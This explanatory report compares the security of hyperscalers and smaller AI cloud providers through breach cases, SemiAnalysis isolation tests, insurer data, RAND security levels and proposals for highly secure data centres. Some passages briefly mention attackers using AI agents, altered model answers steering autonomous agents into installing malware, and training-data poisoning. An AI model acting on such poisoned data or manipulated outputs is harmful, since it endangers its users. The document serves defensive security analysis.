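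According to Microsoft, the flaw exposed only customers who had not followed its advice, for example by keeping secrets in the gateway instead of in a separate vault. The theft required both the flaw and the customer's lapse. Microsoft's repair didn't cancel the stolen credentials, so each customer had to replace its own. Norway's security authority gave a much broader warning than Microsoft's, advising everyone who used the service to assume their secrets had been exposed. An AI firm whose gateway held a login for its model storage would have had to replace it quickly, because the login would have kept working after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

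### An employee at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. He uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. Prosecutors said Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

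A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August a federal judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge acquitted Ding of the espionage charges because the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, but upheld the theft conviction (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

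The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that is right, the case is more worrying for Google, because a disorganized thief kept uploading documents for about a year. A professional spy would presumably have been harder to catch.

The theft also shows why limits on outgoing data do little to protect methods. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes. A terabyte of model weights is more than 160,000 times larger. A limit that would delay the theft of the weights for months would let the documents out within minutes.

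Ding took Google's own secrets, so the case is weak evidence about Google's controls on access to customers' data. It is better evidence about the risk from an AI firm's own employees. Those who develop models need to read confidential documents, and the firm would still have to trust them if it moved into its own data center.

### Suppliers and tenants

Hackers can also enter customers' accounts through a company that both the provider and the customer trust. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that a state-backed group, Storm-0940, had exploited a break-in at the software supplier ConnectWise and misused the credentials of ConnectWise's applications in organizations' Microsoft 365 accounts (*AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*). ARTEX, a tool that uses AI agents to carry out attacks, helped the group work faster.

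Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) points out that Microsoft claimed only that the group had targeted 2,250 organizations. Some headlines said the group had hacked them. The original failure was at ConnectWise. Customers were exposed because they had given its applications access to their accounts, which is a normal way to use such software.

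Tenants were more clearly at fault in a set of attacks that Microsoft described two weeks later in *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026). Microsoft reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for application secrets that organizations had left there, then used those secrets to act inside the organizations' accounts. Microsoft has an interest in finding fault with its customers, but a provider can hardly be blamed for a secret that a customer published on another website. AI agents make such mistakes more dangerous because they can search far more code than a human attacker.

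The most recent large case, and the hardest to classify, is the reported breach of Cloud One, a platform that runs many of the US Air Force's applications. Stone and Satter (2026) reported it on November 27, 2026, in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. Cloud One uses infrastructure from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but the Air Force and its contractors run their own control plane on top of it. One anonymous source said that the intruders had reached this control plane through a software flaw. Rees (2026), in *Air Force Cloud One Breach*, notes that nothing in the reporting suggests a breach of the underlying commercial clouds.

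The next day, an anonymous source told the Associated Press that the intruders had entered in early 2026, but that the breach was a "minor nuisance" that affected no classified or mission-critical systems (carried by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, 2026). The Air Force declined to discuss specific systems. The AP and Reuters reports don't necessarily conflict, because intruders can reach a control plane without using it to open the applications it manages. Reuters' sources put the discovery in about October or November, so if both reports have their dates right, the intruders went unnoticed for months.

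The Air Force is a tenant of the four commercial providers, so the fault probably lay with the Air Force or with a supplier of the flawed software. It isn't clear whether that software was custom-made or a standard product that other organizations also use (Deutscher, 2026, *Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform*). The Air Force responded by blocking updates to applications on the platform, which left staff unable to fix a new batch of serious flaws.

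Cloud One resembles software an AI firm might build to manage its work across several providers. Such a platform makes it easier to move between providers, but it gives an intruder one place from which to reach all of them. Good security at the four providers that Cloud One runs on would not prevent that.

### Why a count of breaches cannot rank providers

Several of these cases involve failures at Microsoft, one involves an employee of Google, and none involves a known break-in to AWS's own systems. It would be a mistake to conclude that AWS is the safest of the three. The number of breaches the public hears about depends on more than the number that happen:

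known breaches = actual breaches × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose provider A has 10 breaches, detects 80 percent of them and discloses 75 percent of those, so the public hears of six. Provider B has 20 breaches, detects 40 percent and discloses half of those, so the public hears of four. Ranking the two by known breaches would make B look safer, although it had twice as many breaches, because A detected and disclosed a larger share of its own.

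Detection can depend on luck. If the State Department had not paid for a log and written its own detection rule, the 2023 intrusion might have gone on for much longer, and Microsoft would have appeared more secure in the meantime. Google and AWS can also miss intruders. Neither company's monitoring detected the Amsterdam researchers' attacks.

Disclosure varies because providers have a lot of freedom over what to publish. Software companies normally register security flaws in a public catalogue. The Board found that cloud providers don't always do so when they can repair a flaw without help from customers. Even the Azure gateway flaw, which required customers to act, had no catalogue number when ThreatRoundup's *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (2026) described it. Microsoft reported the Entra Connect Health flaw in a notice to affected customers, which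 someone shared on Reddit.

Providers also differ in how much they expose to attack. Microsoft handles email and logins for many governments and companies, so spies have more reason to attack it than a provider that mainly rents out servers. In the example above, if A has five times as many customers as B, its rate of breaches per customer is one-tenth of B's. But that rate is also an incomplete measure, because the 2023 intrusion could have reached far more accounts than it did. That intrusion can be counted as one breach, 22 affected organizations or more than 500 affected people.

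Serious breaches are also too rare for a short clean record to mean much. If a provider averages one every two years, and they happen independently, its chance of having none in three years is e^(−1.5), or about 22 percent. A neocloud that launched in 2025 would have a higher chance of a clean record simply because it has had less time to be attacked.

The Board avoided much of this problem by taking one real attack and asking which providers had controls that would have stopped or revealed it. An AI firm can likewise ask each provider it is considering how many customers a thief could impersonate with one stolen signing key, and how soon anyone would notice.

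## Are larger providers more secure than smaller ones?

Providers can't be ranked by counting their known breaches, but running the same tests at many of them gives a better comparison. The main public source of such tests is SemiAnalysis, which rates companies that rent out AI chips. Its results suggest that the best large providers are more secure than most small ones, but that a particular provider's size is a poor guide to its security.

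### Tests at 25 providers

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters supplied by 25 providers, using the access a customer would have. At first they only checked whether the software was up to date, but they later ran full security audits, free of charge. They looked for careless settings and known flaws, some published more than three years earlier. They developed no new attacks, so a hostile tenant with moderate skill could probably have found the same weaknesses.

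The testers told every provider what they had found and how to fix it, and set a 90-day limit. Every provider met it, either by confirming its repairs in writing or by fixing the problem in a way the testers could check. When a provider was slow, silent or confrontational, the testers told its current and prospective customers and its investors.

At one provider, a tenant could see the names of 532 *endpoints*, the points where machines connect to the network. Some names identified other customers. The provider had left the network's default partition active and misconfigured the key that protects its directory. The testers stopped there, so they showed that a tenant could map the network, but not that it could read anyone's data. This test probably dates from November 2025, before the main round.

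Another provider put the testers' four machines in both their own partition and the default one. The machines could detect 80 others on the network but couldn't reach one another. The provider had also left out the key that protects the network's settings. It said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its preparations.

The testers found that one provider's monitoring page, which was supposed to show each customer only its own machines, fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The page merely hid the other tenants' data from view. Those tenants included banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The testers could see project names, how busy the chips were, and how many requests AI models were receiving. They don't report seeing any model weights, but this information would help a thief choose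 a target. The provider fixed the problem within a week.

In the most serious case, one provider's tenants shared machines and parts of the control plane for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on groups of machines. The software was more than two years out of date, the rules meant to block traffic between tenants didn't work properly, and anyone on the internet could connect to the program that managed each machine. These faults created three possible ways into another tenant's environment.

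The testers got one of the three working in an afternoon. At their request, the provider opened a second account for them, and they ran code in it from their first account, so they didn't break into a real customer's environment. The provider needed a few months and several reminders to fix the faults.

One of the real tenants at that provider was a company that sells access to AI models. An intruder could have read its customers' prompts and possibly changed the answers. Changed answers are especially dangerous for customers whose AI agents run commands without asking, because a false answer could make an agent install malicious software on the customer's computer.

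### Large providers in the same tests

The results for Azure were mixed. In one comparison, it passed all four checks for up-to-date software, while an unnamed provider with a low rating failed all four. But in other Azure environments that Nanos and colleagues tested, the Nvidia driver, which controls the chips, was older than the recommended minimum. This suggests that even a hyperscaler may not install fixes everywhere at the same time, though an old driver doesn't prove that a tenant could break in.

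The firm's overall ratings don't follow size either. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) puts the neocloud CoreWeave alone in the top tier, Azure and Oracle in the second with three smaller companies, and Google and AWS in the third. These ratings cover ten subjects, including price, storage and customer support, so AWS's place in the third tier doesn't show that its security is weaker.

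Nanos and colleagues wrote that CoreWeave was the only neocloud with a "hyperscaler mentality" on security. CoreWeave avoids putting several customers on one machine, erases machines before reassigning them, and keeps tenants away from the small management computers inside servers. At more than a dozen other providers, the testers escaped from a container using a flaw for which Nvidia had already released a fix.

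Other evidence favors the hyperscalers. Azure and Google pay six-figure sums for reports of the most serious flaws. Together was the only neocloud Nanos and colleagues knew of that paid for reports of flaws. Most of the neoclouds they tested installed patches on a fixed schedule, monthly or slower, which can leave a newly published flaw open for weeks. Only a handful automatically tracked new security notices.

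### How far the tests can be trusted

The 2026 article names few providers and doesn't report how many failed each test. Its headline claims that "most" neoclouds are bad at security, which may be true, but readers can't check this or calculate separate failure rates for large and small companies. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) does name two companies, FPT Smart Cloud and Ori, whose networks had incorrectly set keys in tests in 2025.

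The sample isn't random, and it could be biased in either direction. A provider that lends a cluster to testers may be more confident in its security than one that refuses. Before the 2025 tests, SemiAnalysis also sent providers its list of criteria, and some then hurried to repair serious flaws they had just learned about, so their ordinary customers may have had worse security than the testers saw. But a cluster assembled in a rush for testers may be worse than one a customer would get.

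Nanos and colleagues also didn't publish equally detailed tests of the hyperscalers. If 40 percent of large and small providers alike had a serious fault, a hyperscaler picked at random would still pass 60 percent of the time, so one good result is weak evidence about hyperscalers as a group. A fair comparison would require running the same tests at AWS, Google and Oracle and publishing the failures.

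SemiAnalysis also sells research to investors and companies that buy AI computing, and alarming results attract readers. The individual findings are still credible because the providers repaired the faults, but it is less certain how common such faults are.

### What providers and suppliers replied

vCluster, which makes the Kubernetes software used in the most serious case, blamed the provider. It pointed out in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that it instructs cloud companies to give each tenant separate machines. The provider had used a shared mode meant for departments of a single company. SemiAnalysis confirmed that this went against vCluster's instructions.

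vCluster also offered an explanation. Many operators are designing the separation between tenants for the first time, while trying to start earning money from expensive chips as soon as possible. They see that each tenant needs its own control plane but assume that software rules are enough to separate the machines' work. The explanation is plausible, although vCluster benefits from it, since it sells products that set up the separate machines it recommends.

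Hedgehog, which sells network management software, drew a different lesson in *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't*. It argues that protection on the server fails as soon as someone makes a mistake there, so the network should separate tenants too, with settings that software generates automatically. Hedgehog used a model, rather than a count of incidents, to estimate that a serious incident reaches about 72 percent of a cluster without such separation and 4 percent with it. Hedgehog also wrote that the tests found such mistakes on servers in all 32 clusters, which is more than SemiAnalysis reported.

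The provider whose endpoints were visible was more concerned with its image. Nanos and colleagues report that its marketing team twice asked them to remove or soften the sentence about the fault, and told them that its engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the month of the test.

### Does a provider's effort reduce break-ins?

The tests found weaknesses but didn't measure how often attackers use them. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at two smaller AI hosts, Lightning AI and Fireworks. The Fireworks breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. Two cases are too few to show whether more careful providers have fewer breaches. Ordinary web hosting gives better evidence, because more than a thousand companies do much the same job and outsiders can count the results.

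*Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem et al., 2017) studied *shared hosting*, in which many websites run on one server. It sampled 442,684 sites at 1,259 providers in 82 countries and recorded 15 signs of security for each site, such as up-to-date software. For each provider, it then counted the sites that appeared on lists of phishing pages, which trick visitors into giving up passwords, or of pages that spread malicious software. The lists covered the second half of 2016.

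In a simple comparison, providers with more outdated publishing software, such as WordPress, had more phishing. But when the researchers also accounted for how many sites used such software at all, providers with more outdated software had less phishing. Attackers apparently targeted sites that had the software, whether or not it was up to date.

To avoid this kind of error, the researchers used *factor analysis*, which finds groups of signs that tend to occur together. They treated each group as a measure of some underlying effort that nobody can observe directly. The choice of provider explained 27 percent of the variation between sites in the security of server software and 20 percent in the security of web applications, but only about 7 or 8 percent in the two groups that depended more on the sites' owners. Providers therefore seem to influence even some software that customers can update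 themselves, perhaps through default settings or by managing it for them.

Large hosts naturally have more bad sites, and size alone explained 71 percent of the differences in phishing site counts. The four measures of effort explained 19 percent of the remaining variation for phishing sites and 10 percent for malicious software. Effort could still make a large difference for a single provider. Among hosts of equal size, the tenth with the best web application security would have only about a quarter as many phishing sites as the tenth with the worst.

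The model also allows a rough estimate of the effect of size. Its coefficients for a tenfold increase in websites and in server addresses are 1.5 and 0.69 for phishing, and 0.46 and 1.6 for malicious software. A host ten times as large on both measures should therefore have

- e^(1.5 + 0.69) ≈ 9 times as many phishing sites
- e^(0.46 + 1.6) ≈ 8 times as many sites with malicious software

A host with ten times as many websites as another has a 10 to 20 percent lower rate of security incidents per website. This advantage is small compared with the fourfold difference between the most and least careful hosts.

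Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues don't prove that effort prevents attacks. Their 15 signs may also reflect how popular or complicated a website is, and the researchers measured them on different sites from the ones attackers had misused. Version numbers can also be misleading. One Dutch provider repaired its customers' software without changing the version number, so its sites looked outdated when they weren't. SemiAnalysis's version checks could be wrong for the same reason.

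AI clusters also face different attackers than web hosts do. Criminals search the whole web for any site with a weakness, while someone trying to steal model weights picks a particular firm and may keep trying for months. The provider's fixes also protect less of the system when a tenant rents bare-metal servers. The study is more relevant to a small AI startup that rents a ready-made cluster and keeps the provider's default settings.

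### Hosted software compared with self-run software

Another way to judge large providers is to compare software they host for customers with similar software that customers run themselves. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, to break into servers running it. According to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), the flaws affected only servers that customers ran, not SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts. The American Hospital Association reported that Microsoft had linked the attacks to groups in China, two of them state-sponsored.

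Customers who ran their own SharePoint servers had to install new updates and replace the servers' keys, because Microsoft's repair earlier that month had only partly fixed the flaws. SharePoint Online customers didn't have to do anything. This is an advantage of hosting, but Microsoft wrote both products, so the incident doesn't show that customers are worse at security than Microsoft. The theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023 had the opposite result, exposing hosted mailboxes but not mail servers that customers ran themselves.

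Insurance claims cover many more incidents. The insurer At-Bay compared the email services its customers used. The figures below come from At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings Report* (2024), an At-Bay press release, and the news article *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023*.

| Email service | Who normally runs it | Incidents compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Google | 54% fewer |
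| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft | 45% more |
| Microsoft Exchange | The customer | 55% more |

If the average incident rate is 1, Google's hosted service had a rate of 0.46, Microsoft's had 1.45 and the self-run one had 1.55. Microsoft's hosted service thus had only about 6 percent fewer incidents than the self-run one, while Google's had 70 percent fewer. Which of the two large hosts a company chose apparently mattered much more than whether it used a host at all. According to Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters*, a second insurer, Coalition, found a similar gap in 2023, when companies using Microsoft 365 were more than twice as likely to make a claim as those using Google Workspace.

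Much of this gap may not come from the providers' security. Financial fraud made up 61 percent of At-Bay's email-related claims in 2023, and a criminal can persuade an employee to send money without breaking into the email service. The two companies' customers may also differ in size. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports that companies with revenue of $100 million to $500 million had more than three times as many email claims as those below $25 million. If Google's customers are smaller on average, they would have fewer claims with any email provider. Claims from Google's customers remained the lowest in 2024, but they more than tripled that year.

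At-Bay found that cloud hosting had a larger advantage for VPNs, which let employees connect to a company's network from outside. Businesses that ran their own VPN equipment were almost four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or no VPN. Because At-Bay combined the last two groups, part of the difference may come from companies that had no VPN to attack. The problem has grown since then. Attackers got in through VPNs in 73 percent of ransomware attacks in 2025, according to At-Bay (2026).

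At-Bay has a commercial interest in these comparisons. It sells a service that monitors customers' systems for intruders, and its announcement recommends services of that type. Google has posted a copy of an earlier At-Bay report on its product website. That report favored hosted email and ranked Google's first. But as an insurer, At-Bay also loses money if it misjudges which customers are risky, so it has good reason to count claims carefully.

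### Size, age, hardware and customers

Large providers also tend to be older, design more of their own hardware and have more demanding customers, so comparing providers by size doesn't isolate the effect of size on security. Nobody appears to have separated the effects of these four factors statistically for AI providers, but individual cases give some idea of how much each matters.

Larger providers can afford better security, but size doesn't guarantee it. Microsoft and Google are both very large, yet their email customers had very different claim rates. Among web hosts, a tenfold difference in size had little effect on the rate of abuse.

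Older providers have had more time to learn from their mistakes. CoreWeave once kept its tenants on shared machines in much the same way as the provider in the most serious SemiAnalysis case. It later replaced that design with its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a large team, according to vCluster. A new provider can now buy a design with separate machines instead of spending years developing one. But older companies also have older systems to maintain, like the one behind Microsoft's stolen key.

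Custom hardware helps, but it isn't essential. CoreWeave separates its bare-metal tenants with Nvidia's BlueField cards, which any provider can buy. The provider that let a tenant's server reach its card also used BlueField, but hadn't configured it correctly.

Pressure from customers may matter most, because it can change a provider's behavior within weeks. Some providers fixed serious flaws as soon as SemiAnalysis told them what it would test. When providers were reluctant, Nanos and colleagues report that informing their customers and investors always led to a good outcome. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* (2025) calls ratings like SemiAnalysis's "live audits" of its engineering. Providers also have a financial incentive to improve security. In 2025, CoreWeave could charge roughly 10 to 15 percent more than its direct competitors for managed clusters, although customers were also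 paying for reliability and support.

Customers don't always push for more security, however. Some of CoreWeave's expert users complained that its restrictions blocked tools they needed to measure how fast their programs ran. Customers can also only press for things they can see. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't audit providers' internal practices, so a provider could get good ratings for years despite a badly guarded signing key or a careless administrator.

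## Could a large provider keep out a determined state?

SemiAnalysis tested the neoclouds using a customer's account and publicly known flaws. An intelligence service can also buy undisclosed flaws or tamper with hardware before it reaches the data center. AI firms and their providers probably couldn't stop a state that made stealing a model one of its top priorities. A specially built site might stop it, but such a site would work very differently from an ordinary cloud.

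### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
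| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budget at level 5 is less than the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for computing power. A state could therefore find it much cheaper to steal a leading model than to train one.

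The ratings cover every way of getting at the weights, digital or physical, so a firm's rating depends on security at its providers as well as at its own offices.

A firm's security level can also fall without any change in its defenses, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. Anthropic concluded in a September 2026 threat report that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop. If so, defenses that used to stop a criminal group may no longer do so.

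### Where AI firms stand

One early public estimate comes from *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk in which Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading AI firms were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. Thiergart thought a few might have started on parts of level 4, while some were much further behind. The guess is well informed, because Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI firms on security. But Thiergart acknowledged that the firms don't publish this information.

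Estimates had hardly risen eighteen months later. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two unnamed people who put both firms at or just below level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both firms' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", though this is also one person's judgment.

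Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Without such access, an assessor can miss weaknesses as well as secret protections. Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 also points to a low rating. According to Faisal, Anthropic called its security insufficient for its more capable models and said that no leading developer was secure enough. Anthropic did not design its safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using previously unknown flaws.

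A break-in the following month supports these modest ratings. Researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got into OpenAI's systems with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). An attack by three people is far closer to level 2 or 3 than to a state operation. But the case doesn't show that Hacktron could have stolen a model, because getting into a company's systems is not the same as reaching its model weights.

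All these estimates are about AI firms. Nobody appears to have published a rating on this scale for AWS, Microsoft, Google or any neocloud, and a low rating for Anthropic doesn't show whether the weak point is in its own offices or at a provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, does discuss the data centers, and concludes that they may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Size alone doesn't keep out state hackers, since a group tied to the Chinese government got into Microsoft's email service in 2023.

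### Has anyone stolen a model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This still appears true a year later. The December 2026 warnings about OpenAI and Anthropic were about what a state could do and didn't identify any stolen model. However, copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

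A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on the model's answers. This is called *distillation*. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said Chinese AI companies were doing this to leading American models. Distillation requires only a customer's access, so better locks and encryption at the data center wouldn't prevent it.

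### What level 5 would require

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what a firm would need to reach level 5. Their first draft, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. They want AI firms to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Contributors include security staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the neocloud Fluidstack, though contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

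The draft is mainly for an AI firm whose models do most of its research. Such a firm might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could give up those sales and cut the model off from the internet.

| | Usual cloud practice | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Customers and staff connect over the internet | None |
| Location of weights | Copies at several sites, often with several providers | Isolated "weight enclaves", each inside one building |
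| Outgoing data | Monitoring and fees, but usually no strict limit | A hardware limit too low for anyone to copy the weights in a useful time |
| Code near the weights | May include researchers' experimental code | Only tested and signed code |
| Links between sites | Encryption | Two encryption devices in a row, from different makers |
| Building | Fences, guards, cameras and badge readers | Also radio shielding, no wireless devices and, where possible, no windows |
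| People on the floor | Staff whose jobs require access | At least two people with the highest level of vetting, who escort everyone else |
| Suppliers | Checks on firmware and some outside reviews | Also inspection of critical parts, and security terms that bind suppliers' suppliers |

Researchers can work from offices in other cities if those offices meet the same standard. They can send questions to a model in an enclave, but they can't write and run code there interactively. They run experiments on other machines in the closed network.

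A firm could have several enclaves but couldn't connect them directly, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A firm would then need enough chips in a single building, which favors providers that can build very large data centers.

The firm's staff rules are strict, but they may not keep out a determined state. All staff fill in a questionnaire modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the firm rechecks them every 13 to 18 months, depending on their access. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop a capable state. They suggest the government may have to help, possibly through new laws. They also don't know how much employee monitoring would be practical under California and Illinois law.

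Today's chips also fall short of the draft, which calls for AI chips that keep the weights hidden from the server they are installed in, even if an intruder controls it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and Nvidia doesn't claim that they stop physical attacks. Chip makers need years to change their designs, so even a hyperscaler with plenty of money couldn't meet the whole draft by buying standard parts.

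A state could also hide material in text or code from the internet that makes a model misbehave after training on it. The draft requires firms to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it first, but Thiergart and colleagues say no existing screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Why a limit on outgoing data helps

The limit on outgoing data is meant to work even if an intruder gets past everything else. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because they can take up terabytes, which nobody can memorize. A simple calculation shows how long a thief would need:

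time to copy a model = size of the weights / limit on outgoing data

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. Copying it at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years, and copying a 1-terabyte model at that rate would take about 50 years.

But 5 kilobits per second is only about 100 words per second, which may be enough to send short results to a research team but not to run a popular chatbot. If a million people each receive 50 characters per second, the site has to send out 400 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the terabyte in less than six hours.

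Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers cross the boundary. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether firms could run models for users at all at level 5.

The limit protects training methods much less, because they take up far less space. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extends the five levels to such methods and identifies 44 ways to attack them. Most leading developers may already take many of the measures at the lower levels. At the higher levels, a firm might need isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions would apply to researchers as well as data center staff, so a provider could supply only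 part of the protection.

### RAND's design for running trained models

A firm that wants to give outside users access to a protected model needs something less closed than the SL5 draft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a site that only runs finished models and protects them at level 5. It divides the site into strictly separate parts and uses *data diodes*, hardware that lets data travel only one way. A typical diode has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, so data physically cannot travel back.

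Questions could enter such a site through one diode and answers could leave through another. An intruder who sent in a malicious command couldn't get a reply by the same route and would have to hide stolen data among the answers. RAND also wants mathematical proofs for the rules for communication between components, like the proof behind AWS's isolation engine. The components would have only the features they need, since every extra feature can contain a flaw.

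RAND's summary of the design doesn't include a price, but it describes a site that would be inconvenient to use, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software would be a serious burden for a firm that often updates its models, and restricted access would make it harder for engineers to repair faults. RAND therefore recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and trial projects rather than for general use.

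RAND says that companies could build such a site today with proven technology, while Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that suitable chips will be available in time. They differ partly because running a finished model requires far fewer functions than AI research does. RAND's claim still needs a practical test, and RAND's next steps are a detailed design and a prototype.

For a research site, the largest drawback might be slower progress. Thiergart said that government clearances take too long for AI firms, which also employ many people who aren't US citizens. Keeping teams from seeing one another's work, as secret government programs do, would slow research too much. Few leading engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert.

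### What isolation does to the savings

A site like this would give up some of the savings of a general cloud. It couldn't use the provider's ordinary control plane or borrow spare machines from other regions. Its guards and technicians would need special vetting, and the provider's other customers, such as banks and shops, wouldn't help pay for them. Updates that reach ordinary customers automatically would have to be tested separately before anyone carried them in.

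Several AI firms could still divide the cost of the design, the proofs and the vetting program. The formula for cost per customer, (F + s × G)/n + v, shows how much they would save, where n is the number of customers and s is the number of sites. Suppose the shared design and programs cost F = $2 billion, securing each site costs G = $500 million, and each firm's own requirements cost v = $100 million. These numbers are invented because reliable public prices don't seem to exist.

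| Arrangement for five firms | Cost per firm |
|---|---|
| Each develops its own design and site | $2.6 billion |
| All use one design, but each has its own site | $1.0 billion |
| All share one design and one site | $0.6 billion |

In this example, sharing the design saves each firm $1.6 billion, and sharing the building saves another $0.4 billion. If securing a site cost $2 billion and the design $500 million, the two savings would be reversed. Much of the case for a common building therefore depends on the cost of securing a site, which nobody has published.

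Hyperscalers have an advantage in developing the design, because they already make their own security chips and often run separate regions for government customers. A neocloud could build a site to the same design if someone else paid for the development.

### Should rival AI firms share one secure site?

The main argument for a shared site is that no firm may be willing to pay for one alone. A firm that spends billions on level 5 and slows its own research could lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If all the leading firms joined, none would fall behind the others. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues for public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. More than 20 experts helped set the paper's priorities. They ranked partnerships between government and AI firms sixth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware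 module for model weights eighth. The module would be another fixed cost that firms could share.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI firms and could profit from the recommendations. The authors disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Others have reached similar conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says private companies may lack the resources or information to develop adequate protection alone. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI firms could do much more and that the government should require it.

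A shared site could also make government help easier to arrange. An intelligence agency could warn one operator about a planned attack instead of five firms, and officials could vet one group of data center staff. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the strongest network encryption devices are available only to the US government and its contractors. Their draft would have a firm's own security chief certify its site, but they question how much that would prove. Government inspectors could examine a shared site instead, though they could also inspect separate ones.

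However, a shared site, like any shared provider, gives a state more reason to attack it, and one break-in or drone strike could affect all the firms. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions at AI data centers can put vital national functions at risk. A second shared site would reduce this danger but would require more guards and vetted staff, as well as another copy of the weights.

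The firms would also need protection from one another. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Five firms could share a hall if each needs only a rack, but little more than a fence and a power supply if each needs a building. They also haven't settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression between protected areas. Isolating power matters because someone who measures a machine's electricity use may learn something about its work. The Foundation for American Innovation compared security standards only for sites with one owner and one tenant, and it warned that other ownership arrangements would complicate the problem.

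The firms could avoid some of these problems by using one design in separate buildings. They would still share the development costs, and an intruder or a drone would reach only one of them at a time. But a flaw in the shared design would affect them all, and each firm would have to find its own vetted staff.

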